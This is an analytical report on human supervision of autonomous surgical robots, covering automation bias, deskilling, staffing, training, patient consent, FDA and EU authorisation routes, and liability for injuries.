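An alarm also makes the task easier, because it signals that something is wrong. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes an experiment on failures without a warning. The researchers classified each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and tested drivers with and without an extra mental task. A surgical version could measure how long the instrument would take to reach something it must not touch. This would be more useful than measuring reaction time alone, because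 a slow reaction does no harm when the instrument is in open space.

Experience with robots also affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. An experienced surgeon may still be a novice at judging whether a robot is in trouble.

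Experiments with surgical robots provide limited evidence about supervision. *STITCH* (2024) describes a suturing robot that works under a surgeon who is ready to take over at any moment. It completed an average of 4.47 sutures with human intervention, but this figure does not measure how many problems the human missed. In STAR's experiments on live pigs, people corrected 29 stitches, which shows that they can catch a badly placed needle when the robot waits before firing it, but not how often they fail to.

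Researchers could directly measure how well a supervising surgeon catches errors by staging one in, say, one clip out of fifty and counting how many errors the surgeon stops in time. No one seems to have tested a learned surgical policy this way.

### When the robot is usually right

Even a surgeon with plenty of time may approve a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The clearest measurements of this bias come from medical images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct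 82% and about 45% of the time, respectively.

This is a warning for any system in which the surgeon approves the robot's plan. Suppose the robot proposes a wrong position for 10 clips in every 1,000. A surgeon who rejects 80% of these lets 2 through, while one who rejects 45% lets 5 or 6 through. More could get through in practice, because the robot and the surgeon are likely to struggle with the same patients. If inflamed tissue leads the robot to mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the surgeon may make the same mistake.

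The mammography figures don't apply directly to surgery. Rating a mammogram requires a fine judgement about a still image, whereas a clip heading for the liver is obviously wrong. Surgeons are also responsible for the patient in front of them, which may make them more careful than volunteers in an experiment. But a good surgical robot would make far fewer mistakes than the system in the experiment, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare events.

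A human and a machine together can also perform worse than one of them alone. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites evidence that such combinations do better than humans alone but, on average, significantly worse than the better of the two. The results are worst for tasks that involve decisions. This evidence comes from many kinds of work and may not hold for surgery, but hospitals shouldn't assume that a supervisor always makes a good robot safer.

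One precaution is to ask the surgeon to mark where a clip should go before seeing the robot's proposed position. If the two positions differ, the robot waits. This takes longer, but the surgeon's judgement is then independent of the robot's.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A surgeon who takes over must also be skilled enough to finish the operation. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a doctor's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

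According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced this software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

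The Hospitalist reports that after AI was introduced, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be performed with or without it. Doctors therefore couldn't have reserved the software for difficult patients. But the comparison between the periods before and after AI was introduced was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have fallen for some other reason. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

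The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Budzyń's team took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. It could also be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months is likely to do worse later anyway.

For beginners, some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. Randomised trials found that the software increased detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday use have cast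 doubt on this.

Colonoscopy software leaves the doctor to move the instrument, whereas a surgical robot would take over the movements as well. The loss of skill could therefore be greater in surgery. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot successfully clips the duct in 95 of them. The surgeon would then clip only five ducts a year, probably in the most difficult patients. Surgeons who learned before the robot arrived might keep their skills for years, but their trainees would never have had the same practice. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon interviewed in *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), describes teaching the basics as a major concern for training programmes.

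A hospital can slow this loss by having surgeons do some routine cases by hand. If one operation in five is manual, the surgeon in the example gets 20 ordinary cases a year as well as about four difficult ones. The hospital gives up some of whatever benefit the robot provides.

### One surgeon for several operations

Suppose a surgeon supervises three robots at once, and each needs six two-minute interventions an hour. The surgeon then spends 36 minutes of every hour on 18 interventions, or 60% of the time.

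The remaining 24 minutes look like a comfortable margin, but the requests don't arrive one after another. While the surgeon helps one patient, each of the other two robots asks for help every ten minutes on average. In two minutes, the expected number of new requests is 2 × 2/10 = 0.4. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33

A second request therefore arrives during about a third of interventions, or roughly six times an hour. The patient then waits about a minute on average. This may be fine if the robot has dropped a needle, but not if an artery is bleeding.

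Each intervention may also take longer than the repair itself, because the surgeon has to switch from one patient's anatomy to another's. If switching adds one minute, the surgeon is busy 90% of the time and a second request arrives during 45% of interventions. If each robot needs only one two-minute intervention an hour, the surgeon is busy 10% of the time and the share of interventions interrupted by a second request falls to about 6%. Supervising several robots is practical only when they rarely need help, which is also when automation bias and loss of skill are likely to be worst.

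Real requests would not be fully independent. Staggering the start times could keep the difficult steps from coinciding, but a faulty software update could trigger requests for help from all three robots at once. A second surgeon on standby would reduce both the waiting and the labour saved.

There seems to be no study of one surgeon supervising several autonomous operations. The nearest evidence is only loosely related. *AURA* (2026) used 29 recorded scenarios to simulate people supervising robots that navigate city streets. There were fewer takeovers when the human kept control for longer after each one, partly because a robot under human control can't request help. If a surgeon supervising three operations stayed with one to finish a difficult step, that robot might also request help less often, but the other two patients would wait longer.

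*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, from King's College London, argues that clinicians must always keep responsibility, decision-making and supervisory control. It says that AI trained on past data will struggle with emergencies and unusual patients, that surgeons usually understand the situation best, and that it becomes unclear who is to blame for errors when a machine makes the decisions. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) similarly argues that greater autonomy need not mean less human oversight, since staff still choose the robot's task, set it up and position the patient.

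The main objection is that constant oversight cancels much of the benefit. SRT-H was slower than an expert surgeon, so a surgeon who had to watch it throughout would lose time. Some benefits would remain, such as more consistent stitches or less exposure to radiation. But someone would have to demonstrate these improvements in quality or safety for each procedure, and they wouldn't make surgeons available to more patients.

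A robot that replaces an assistant avoids this problem because the surgeon is there anyway. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists several experiments with cameras that move by themselves. In one, with ten participants, the task took about 25% less time than with the standard set-up, and workload fell. Automating the assistant's work is a more promising start than asking one surgeon to watch three patients.

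Surgeons can stay in charge without watching every movement, but nobody has shown which steps are safe to leave unwatched. Until somebody does, the cautious approach is to have one surgeon per patient for any step that can cause serious injury. This makes the surgeon responsible for mistakes they may have had only a second to stop. Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI*, argues that clinicians should answer only for the decisions they control. By this standard, a surgeon who approves a clip position is much more responsible for the result than one who fails to stop a sudden movement.

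### Practising for the moment of takeover

Surgeons need to practise taking over, because they will rarely have to do it with a good robot. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* describes a simulator that introduces robot faults while the surgeon operates. The faults are based on accidents reported to the FDA, including one in which the system becomes temporarily unavailable. The same method could train surgeons to supervise a learned policy by simulating errors such as a clip heading for the wrong duct.

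The exercises should include false alarms and errors that trigger no alarm, because surgeons will otherwise learn to wait for one. In the driving study, practice improved awareness slightly but not speed, so training surgeons to describe what is happening may be more useful than training them to react faster. For example, an instructor could stop the exercise and ask which structure the robot is holding and what it will do next.

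The whole team also needs to practice for failures that disable the console. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends that teams agree in advance on the steps for troubleshooting and for switching to another technique, and rehearse them together.

The rest of the team can also see things that the surgeon can't. Marano and colleagues explain that the console gives the surgeon a detailed view of the tissue but can cut them off from the rest of the room. A bedside assistant may notice two robot arms about to collide, and an anaesthetist may notice falling blood pressure before any blood appears on the screen. Marano and colleagues warn that giving the console more control may speed up one task while making the team slower to respond to an emergency.

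It would make sense to let anyone in the room stop the robot but only the responsible surgeon restart it. An unnecessary stop usually delays the operation by only a few seconds, but if a nurse has to persuade the surgeon first, the robot may stop too late. This works only if staff feel free to stop the robot. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-makers have sometimes ignored colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. It expects scrub nurses to take on monitoring automated tasks, and suggests that hospitals may need new staff to coordinate them. A nurse who is counting instruments and preparing the next clip can't also watch a robot closely, so the monitoring may need an extra person.

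### What patients should be told

Patients seem to expect closer supervision than the economic case assumes. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a medical centre in Tennessee. Of these, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot, but all 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot was doing the work.

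About 43% of them were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% would let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. These are hard to separate for a VLA, because a robot that chooses where to put a clip is both controlling an instrument and making a decision that could injure the bile duct.

The participants may have been more favourable to the technology than patients in general. The researchers contacted 572 people to recruit 50, and began each interview by explaining the technology and some of its benefits. The answers were also about imaginary operations, so they are better evidence of what patients want to know than of what they would choose.

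Of the respondents, 98% wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% wanted to know the risk of unexpected complications, and 86% asked about the team's experience. About three-quarters wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Some feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the ability to take over, a worry the colonoscopy study also raised. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect to hear about.

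A useful consent conversation would cover which steps the robot performs, who watches it, and whether that person is also responsible for other patients. It should also cover how often surgeons have had to intervene with this version of the system, and how often the patient's own surgeon still does the operation by hand. Patients should be able to choose an operation without robotic autonomy. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* adds that patients should be asked to consent separately to the hospital using their data to train future models.

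Nobody can fully explain to a patient why a learned policy makes a particular movement. The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, a summary of a panel debate, raises the concern that consent becomes a formality if the surgeon can't explain the robot's choices. Requiring an explanation seems too strict, since patients already accept drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood if trials have measured the benefits and risks. Those measurements mostly don't exist yet for autonomous surgery, and a surgeon asking for consent would have to tell the patient that.

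## FDA authorisation and liability in the United States

In the United States, the FDA decides how much evidence a company must produce before it can sell a surgical robot. The amount depends on what the company says the robot is for, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether a similar device is already on sale. The route to market also affects whom an injured patient can sue.

### Three routes to market

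The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and has put every surgical robot it has cleared in Class II, the middle class. Most came through the 510(k) route, including 44 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues studied. This route requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ only if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests often provide enough evidence.

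A new kind of device has no predicate, so by default the law puts it in Class III, the highest class. If the risk is low to moderate, the company can request De Novo classification instead. The FDA decides whether general rules and "special controls" for that type of device, such as a required test or warning, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The other five robots, including the AquaBeam prostate robot, went through De Novo classification. Later devices can use a De Novo device as their predicate.

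Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). The company has to show that the device is safe and effective with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, instead of relying on the device's similarity to an older one. The FDA also reviews how the company makes the device, and later changes that affect safety or effectiveness need FDA approval.

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a new device by comparing it with an earlier one, called its predicate. The FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, in 1993 as a Class II device with a minor supporting role in surgery. Each new robot can differ a little from its predicate, so the latest one may have little in common with the first. Lee and colleagues warn that this "predicate creep" could let highly complex devices onto the market without matching clinical evidence.

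### Why intended use matters so much

The FDA assesses the evidence for a device against its intended use, which it infers mostly from the company's claims and labelling. *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (The Gray Sheet, 2015) reports that industry and physicians asked the agency at a meeting that year to regulate surgical robots by function, like any other surgical tool. The agency did the opposite, and Shapiro and Mullen complained in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021) that it now cleared new robots only for specific procedures, almost as if they were treatments responsible for long-term results.

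Suppose a company wants to sell a VLA robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct. The company's statement of intended use might limit the robot to planned gallbladder removals in adults, after a surgeon has exposed and identified the duct, and with that surgeon watching throughout. The company would need much more evidence to claim that the robot can identify the duct by itself or that it reduces bile duct injuries.

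The company would struggle to find a predicate, because FDA policy doesn't let it take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. Versius has FDA authorisation for gallbladder removal, but a surgeon teleoperates it. AquaBeam cuts soft tissue automatically, but it is used in the prostate. Moon Surgical's Maestro has AI software called ScoPilot that moves the camera during keyhole surgery, but it doesn't clip or cut.

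The company could name Versius as its predicate and argue that the VLA raises no different questions of safety. This seems hard to defend, because the VLA raises the questions of whether the robot will mistake one duct for another and whether the surgeon can stop it in time, which don't arise with a teleoperated robot. A De Novo request is more plausible for the first such robot. If the FDA decided that no special controls could make the risk acceptable, it would require a PMA. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will need one, but a level 2 robot that cuts the wrong duct can also cause a life-changing injury.

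If the FDA granted a De Novo request for a robot, the company's rivals could name that robot as a predicate in their own 510(k) applications. The special controls that the FDA wrote for the first robot would then largely determine how much testing later robots received.

### From the bench to the first patient

In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on applications for robotically assisted surgical devices. Its topics include delay, control of the instruments, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). For the clipping robot, bench tests would have to show that it places clips accurately, that the clips hold, and that the robot stops safely when a camera freezes. Tests in live animals would add breathing and bleeding to the test conditions. Surgeons would also have to try supervising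 the robot, preferably with some staged errors.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity demands in its draft guidance and to address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Simulation matters a lot for a VLA because it would let a company run far more tests, but current surgical simulators model force, tearing and bleeding poorly.

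Before trying the robot on a patient, the company would need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which allows a study of a device that the FDA has not authorised for that use. A study that could seriously harm participants needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. The company submits its earlier test results and trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to respond. The agency can allow an early feasibility study, usually with fewer than ten patients at first, before the design is final.

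Even a robot already on sale may need an investigational device exemption (IDE) for a new use. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), FDA said it knew of allegations that researchers were using robots for mastectomies, a use it had not cleared, without the required oversight.

A larger trial would then compare the robot with ordinary surgery. As the calculation for SRT-H showed, a basic safety claim might require a thousand operations without a bile duct injury. The FDA might accept a smaller trial that measured how often surgeons intervened, and require further study once the robot was on sale. There is some precedent for asking for more evidence when robots are more automated, since six of the seven level 2 and level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found came with clinical data, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1.

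The label would have to state which patients, cameras, clips and robot models the company had tested, and what training the surgeon needs. The FDA draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example of a model card, which briefly summarises an AI model and its performance. A useful card for this robot would report its average success rate and its failures when the duct and artery were in unusual positions.

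Once the system is on sale, the company would have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can also order further studies. A registry of every operation would provide an injury rate, which those reports can't, and could record how often surgeons took over from the robot.

### The IDEAL framework

The FDA can authorise a surgical device before surgeons know how the new technique compares with the old one. The IDEAL framework, published in *The Lancet* in 2009, describes how that knowledge should build up in five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A later version for devices adds a preclinical stage.

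The clipping robot would go through these stages:

- Idea: one or a few carefully chosen patients, to find out whether the procedure is possible and what goes wrong.
- Development: a few dozen patients at one or two hospitals, while the team improves the robot and reports every case in order, including failures.
- Exploration: more patients and hospitals, to measure how surgeons learn to supervise it and to agree on what a full trial should measure.
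- Assessment: a comparison with standard surgery, preferably randomised.
- Long-term study: a registry that looks for rare injuries and for changes in performance.

IDEAL is voluntary, and a company could get 510(k) clearance before the assessment stage. IDEAL also assumes that the technique has more or less settled by the main trial. If the company retrains the robot's policy halfway through, the two halves of the trial test different policies. The simplest solution is to freeze the policy for the trial, but the company may have a newer one by the time it gets results.

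### Open-ended commands and a borrowed model

A VLA is attractive mainly because a surgeon can tell it to do many things, but the FDA authorises a device for a stated purpose. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency acknowledged that open-ended inputs make it harder to confine a product's intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A surgeon who has just watched the robot clip the duct might ask it to clip the artery, even if the FDA has reviewed only the first task. The law generally lets doctors use a device in ways that the FDA has not reviewed, and with a VLA this would take only a one-sentence instruction. The company could make the robot refuse any command outside a short list, which would make testing easier but give up much of the model's generality.

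The FDA's paper was about generative AI, but it probably covers many VLAs. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency defines these devices as ones in which generative models are integral to the output or functionality. Some surgical policies may fit this definition because they generate their movements from random noise. The FDA's paper suggests judging risk by what the device does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. A robot that cuts a duct would rank high on both, though continuous supervision might lower its position on the first.

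No company could test every image and instruction such a robot might receive. The FDA's suggested approach resembles the way hospitals assess doctors, who also qualify without facing every possible case. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, then "clinical confirmation" using anything from old patient data to a randomised trial.

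The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a surgeon who ties good knots in one light will tie them well in another, but GR00T-H did clearly worse when researchers changed the wound and the lighting. Some of the cheaper forms of confirmation also work poorly for robots. In shadow deployment, the model would propose movements during real operations while a surgeon did the work. Researchers could see that the model had chosen the wrong duct, but not how its errors would build up, because the surgeon's movements determine the next image.

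A robot maker may also build on another company's base model, such as NVIDIA's GR00T. The robot maker is responsible for its application to the FDA but may know little about the base model's training data. The supplier could send confidential details directly to the FDA in a master file, which the agency can consult without showing it to the robot maker. If the robot maker used a fixed copy of the model, the supplier could not change the robot's behaviour remotely, but the robot would go without later corrections until its maker had tested them.

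### Updating a learned policy

Significant changes to a device normally require a new application. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get permission for specified changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance applies to all three routes.

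A predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the company will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Under the plan, the company can release an update without another application, provided it passes the agreed tests. The changes must generally keep the device within its original intended use.

Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, cite a PCCP that the FDA has cleared for Maestro's camera software. A policy that clips ducts would need stricter limits. The likely answers for some common changes are:

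| Change to the clipping robot | Could a PCCP cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more recordings of the same task | Probably | The company can specify the data and tests in advance |
| Stopping at a higher level of confidence | Probably | The main cost is more requests for help, which tests can measure |
| A replacement camera with slightly different optics | Perhaps | The plan would need limits on the optics and tests near those limits |
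| A new base model from the supplier | Probably not | Any behaviour could change, in ways nobody can describe beforehand |
| Learning separately at each hospital after every operation | Probably not | Nobody could test each new version before the next patient |
| Operating on severely inflamed gallbladders | Very unlikely | The robot would treat patients outside its original use |
| Closing the clip without the surgeon's approval | Very unlikely | The change removes a safeguard |

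Even simple retraining requires demanding tests. If the old version fails in 1% of bench runs, the company needs about a thousand runs to have a good chance of showing that the new version fails in fewer than 2%. It also has to test the exact version it will release, because further training can make a policy worse, as Bao and colleagues found.

The 2022 law also limits predicate creep by letting a rival compare its robot only with the version that the FDA originally authorised, without the changes made under the plan.

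### Where FDA guidance stands

The FDA has final guidance on PCCPs, but its broader guidance on AI-enabled device software has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency wants to finalise this draft in the 2027 fiscal year, along with the surgical robot guidance. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026.

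The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on generative AI in medical devices. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI for mental health. The committee's advice isn't binding, and neither meeting focused on surgical robots.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper sets no requirements, and the agency continues to use its existing risk-based approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Other lawyers, writing in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), think that assessing devices like doctors would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's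 job. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with highly autonomous robots, because the FDA regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine mostly to others.

In other areas, the agency has been loosening its rules. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians and removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026). A surgeon supervising a robot would face both problems. The revision would not exempt the clipping robot, or probably even software that only suggested a clip position, because software that analyses medical images still counts as a device.

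### How much evidence to demand before sale

Guzman and colleagues want tougher rules for surgical AI because a surgeon often can't undo a wrong action. Their paper is an unfinished draft on the website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). For the riskiest devices, they call for De Novo or PMA review and randomised trials large enough to measure safety. Once devices are on sale, companies would have to submit monthly performance reports, contribute to a registry and build in automatic shutdown triggers.

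The draft doesn't yet say how many operations a trial needs, and its risk categories overlap. It puts semi-autonomous instruments with human oversight in the middle category, but semi-autonomous surgical systems and the teleoperated Versius in the top one. The most useful criterion is whether a device can start an irreversible action by itself. The clipping robot would then belong in the top category unless a surgeon has to approve each clip and cut.

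Singer, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes central gatekeeping by regulators or surgeons because he thinks it slows innovation and protects established companies. He would rely instead on patient choice, published results, independent evaluators and clear liability. Lee and colleagues, who favour more regulation suited to autonomy, also acknowledge that PMA could keep out small companies and leave behind specialties with small markets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful devices.

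If a robot would prevent some bile duct injuries, each year of delay means more patients hurt by ordinary surgery. But nobody yet knows whether a VLA robot would prevent injuries or cause them, and patients can't choose sensibly without that information. Companies also have little reason to pay for a large trial if they can sell the robot without one.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could be a reasonable compromise for the clipping robot if sales started at a few hospitals that recorded every operation and agreed in advance when to stop. It would be much riskier if monitoring relied on the existing injury reports.

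### Dividing a claim after an injury

If a robot closes a clip across the main bile duct while the surgeon is watching, the patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, mostly under state law. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues note in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* that there is little formal precedent for injuries involving surgical AI, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases.

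In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the surgeon provided worse care than a reasonably competent surgeon would have, and that this caused the injury. The claim would be strong if the surgeon had approved an obviously wrong clip position or was looking at a phone. It would be weaker if the robot had moved suddenly and left the surgeon a second to react. But surgeons can't count on blaming the machine. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, and that surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship".

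The hospital could be negligent if it bought the robot without checking that it suited its patients, failed to install a safety update, or kept using a version that performed badly. Assigning one surgeon to two patients could also count against the hospital. Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to be formally certified for each AI tool. If that were introduced, a surgeon's failure to tell the patient that they weren't certified could support a claim for lack of informed consent, even if the surgeon had supervised well.

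A product liability claim against the manufacturer could allege a defective design, a manufacturing fault in that particular robot, or a failure to warn. A failure-to-warn claim would fit if the company knew that the policy confused the duct and artery in some patients but left this off the label. A design claim is harder, because many states require the patient to show that a safer design was feasible. For a learned policy, the safer design might be an earlier version of the model or the same robot with a pause before each clip. The patient's experts would need the recordings and the model to test either alternative.

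A jury can divide fault among the manufacturer, the surgeon and the hospital. If it set damages at $1 million and assigned them 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault respectively, their shares would be $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. Contracts can change who finally pays. For example, a manufacturer may require the hospital to cover some of its losses.

### When federal law blocks the claim

The manufacturer's share of liability may depend on how the robot reached the market. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court treats a successful injury claim as a state requirement, so federal law can override the claim, which is known as pre-emption.

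In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route. It reasoned that the FDA had checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one and had not set specific requirements for its design. It noted that 510(k) reviews averaged 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval (PMA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most claims over a balloon catheter that had a PMA, because the FDA had approved that particular design and label.

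Even when a device has a PMA, patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example if it built the robot differently from the approved design. A patient could probably make this argument if a company released an update that failed the tests in its PCCP.

The Supreme Court has not decided how pre-emption applies to devices authorised through the De Novo pathway, which may be the most likely route for the clipping robot. The FDA writes special controls for each new type of device, so a manufacturer could argue that these controls override conflicting state requirements. A patient could reply that the controls are general and leave most of the design to the company. The result might differ from one control to another.

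Pre-emption protects the manufacturer but generally not the surgeon or the hospital, because malpractice law doesn't set requirements for the device. In the $1 million example, a PMA could free the manufacturer from paying its $500,000. Depending on the state, the surgeon and the hospital might have to pay it, or the patient might never receive it. Singer wants manufacturers to answer for defects in the systems they design, train and update. For robots with a PMA, Congress would probably have to change the law first.

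## European rules on oversight, devices and product liability

To sell a surgical robot in the European Union, a manufacturer has to satisfy a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. No central EU agency authorises these robots as the FDA does in the United States. From August 2028, the notified body's assessment should also cover the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which include rules on human supervision. A new liability law makes it easier for injured patients to sue.

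### Device class and the notified body

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), is the European Union's main law on devices. It sorts them into classes I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III. As in the United States, the class depends on the device's intended use. Teleoperated robots for soft tissue are generally in class IIb. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device, so adding a VLA to such a robot would not automatically change the robot's class.

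Rule 22 of the MDR could still move the robot to class III. It covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they treat the patient, such as automated defibrillators. A robot that identifies the cystic duct in a camera image and then cuts the duct arguably falls under this rule. The manufacturer could reply that recognising a duct isn't diagnosis, especially if a surgeon has already identified it. If both rules apply, the stricter one determines the class.

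The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its risk analysis, software tests, bench tests and clinical evidence. It can ask for more tests, but it mostly works from documents. It reviews the files for a sample of the manufacturer's class IIb devices and for every class III device. For class III devices, the manufacturer normally also has to run a clinical study on patients. *MedTech Monthly* (2026), published by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that the European Commission adopted a regulation in May 2026 to make these assessments more predictable and consistent.

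The MDR lets a manufacturer use clinical data from an equivalent device, although it has no system of predicates. The two devices must be similar technically, biologically and clinically, and the technical comparison includes their software algorithms. A company would therefore struggle to use results from the teleoperated Versius to support a robot controlled by a VLA.

### When the AI Act applies

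The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an article about note-taking software, gives two conditions for a medical tool to be high-risk. The tool must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR must require a notified body to assess the device. A robot in class IIb or III meets both conditions.

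In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only automation or convenience. Software whose failure would endanger health still counts, and this includes a policy that automates clipping, because it can cut the wrong duct.

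The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including surgical robots, and on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Some robots may be exempt from these duties for longer. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include robots for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the robot's control policy, though it isn't clear how much retraining counts as a significant change.

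Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union has separate designation codes for AI that processes images, AI that learns from its environment and generative AI. A VLA robot could fall under several of these codes, which may limit the choice of notified body.

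### Device law may take over

The EU may still change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. The Act lists product laws in two sections. Its requirements apply directly to products under Section A, and the notified body checks them during the normal assessment. For products under Section B, most of the requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the law for that product. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

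The European Parliament had voted by a large majority in March 2026 to move devices as well, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep parallel duties under both laws, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council prevailed.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move using the example of software that helps detect cancer. The software's maker must already show clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate process for the AI would repeat the work without making patients safer. The argument is weaker for supervision, because the MDR has general rules on user error but nothing as specific as Article 14 of the AI Act.

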